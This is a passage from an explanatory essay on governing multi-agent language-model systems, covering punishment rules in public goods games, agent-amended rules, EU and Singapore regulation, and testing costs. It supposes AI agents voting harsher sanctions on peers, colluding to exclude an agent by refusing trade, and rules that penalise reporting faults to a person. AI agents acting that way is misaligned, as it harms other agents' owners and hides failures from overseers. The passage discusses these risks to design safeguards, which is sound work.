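A graduated version of the evolved rule could start with a warning. For a second breach, one contributor would spend a token on punishment, and from the third breach all five would. A calculating free-rider could gain 7.5 tokens from the first breach and 4.5 from the second before free-riding became unprofitable. The total of 12 tokens is 2 per cent of what a full contributor earns in 40 rounds. If the record cleared every ten rounds, the free-rider could do this four times and gain 8 per cent. But a contributor wrongly recorded as free-riding once would lose nothing, instead of 15 tokens. This seems a good trade where records are unreliable, but nobody has tested it on its own with language-model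 agents.

An expiry date makes somebody look at the rule again, but conditions can change the day after approval. Combining the date with a trigger would be safer. In the public goods game, the software could suspend the punishment rule whenever the multiplier falls below 1, because contributing then destroys value.

Deleting a written rule also may not be enough to suspend it, because agents may keep following it while their recent messages still reflect it. Each agent in Niranjani and colleagues' experiments keeps 25 messages in memory, including promises to contribute 10 tokens. An operator can test for this by removing the rule halfway through a simulation and counting the rounds until the agents' behaviour changes.

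### Letting agents amend the rules

Niranjani and colleagues propose using a search to find an initial set of rules, which the agents then amend as conditions change. Nobody has tested this combination, but they have some evidence for letting agents amend the rules. At all three multipliers, groups that wrote their own rules scored higher than groups without rules, probably because they could see the multiplier they were playing with.

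Amendments would help most with outdated rules, though not immediately. If agents vote every ten rounds and the multiplier falls to 0.75 just after a vote, each player loses 25 tokens by obeying the order to contribute until the next vote. The agents' own rules didn't fully solve the problem either, since self-governing groups earned about 8.8 tokens per player each round at that multiplier when they could have kept 10.

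The greater danger is that the agents could make the rules harsher. The voting software lets them add, modify or repeal any rule by simple majority, so four agents could vote to punish the other two. Every amendment also creates a rule set that nobody has tested, so the original approval would mean very little. A reasonable compromise would let agents repeal or soften a sanction immediately but require a person to approve a new or harsher one. The power to repeal should cover only sanctions, because a hostile majority might otherwise remove a ban on theft. These limits are untested too, but the software already separates additions from repeals, so a trial would be easy to set up.

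### What law and guidance require

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring some of these checks. Developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, override their output and stop them. Those who use them must assign oversight to competent people with the necessary authority, but none of these duties apply yet. The law applies in part and will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. The amendment that delayed it entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

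According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, the duties on high-risk AI systems will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those used in hiring and credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. The delay was partly to give companies time to obtain the technical standards. The duties would apply to a group of trading agents if it did something on the law's list, such as screening job applicants, but not just because its members punish one another.

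The Act's ban on social scoring has applied since February 2025. It covers AI systems that rate people over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics, if the rating leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated context. A reputation score for an AI agent falls outside the ban because the agent isn't a person. The ban could become relevant if the score followed the agent's owner, for example if a lender refused somebody credit because their booking agent had cancelled too many restaurant bookings. The 2026 amendment added two bans. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, describes them as covering sexual images made without consent and child sexual abuse material, so neither concerns rules for agents.

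The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied generally since February 2024, gives more help to people whose agents lose access. A service that hosts users' content must give reasons when it suspends an account because that content is illegal or breaks the terms of service. Larger platforms must also handle complaints for free and may not decide them by automated means alone. After a warning, they must temporarily stop processing complaints from anyone who frequently files clearly unfounded ones, which is similar to reducing the influence of agents that file false reports. But these rights belong to the user, and the duty to give reasons concerns information the user has provided, so it is doubtful whether it covers a ban for cancelling three restaurant bookings.

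Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The voluntary framework advises organisations to limit agents' access and autonomy, decide which actions need a person's approval, test agents before deployment and monitor them afterwards. It mainly concerns what agents do to the outside world. The Cooperative AI Foundation's 2025 research report, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, is also non-binding. It covers relations between agents and groups the ways these can fail into miscoordination, conflict and collusion.

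None of these documents limits the penalties one agent may impose on another, or requires anyone to test a discovered rule with false accusers. An operator whose agents all belong to one company and affect nobody else could install the evolved punishment rule today without justifying it to anyone. If the agents belong to different people, consumer and contract law may protect the owners, but they would have to show that the rule harmed them.

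### The cost of checking, and outright bans

A fairly thorough test of the punishment rule might compare games with and without it under three multipliers, three populations and two models, with ten runs of each. That makes 360 runs, or 540 to 900 hours of computing. Niranjani and colleagues used roughly 500 hours for their whole study and finished in about two weeks by running simulations in parallel, so this test would delay a deployment by weeks. That delay would be excessive for a rule that affects six agents in a closed game, but reasonable for a platform on which thousands of people depend.

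Checking individual reports after deployment also takes computing, though screening them first can reduce the amount. In 8 of the 12 settings in Ye and Steinhardt's simulations, the mechanism that discounts agents with a record of false reports used less computing on verification than checking every report. Across the settings it used between 63 and 171 per cent as much, so the saving isn't guaranteed. People's time will often be scarcer than computing, and operators can save it by reserving human review for long suspensions and other serious penalties.

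A flat ban avoids most of this work, and it suits penalties that nobody can reverse, such as deleting an agent's memory as punishment or permanently excluding an agent without a person's decision. Operators would lose little, because they can suspend a dangerous agent and store its memory while someone investigates. Koster and colleagues' planner needed only brief exclusions to sustain a shared fund. Operators should also ban penalties for appealing or for reporting a fault to a person. A search could easily favour such penalties if complaints lowered its score, and the penalties would hide evidence that a rule was failing.

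The same reasoning gives weaker support for banning all peer punishment. An operator can repay tokens lost to punishment. Among people, the option to punish has raised group earnings in some settings and lowered them in others, and testing can show which effect it has in a given case.

Bans work only if they cover the effect as well as the action. Software that blocks the command to remove an agent won't stop five agents from refusing all trade with a sixth. An operator could monitor how long any agent goes without access to shared resources and have a person investigate after, say, five rounds. That would catch exclusions that no written rule mentions, though it would also flag some agents that had only broken down.
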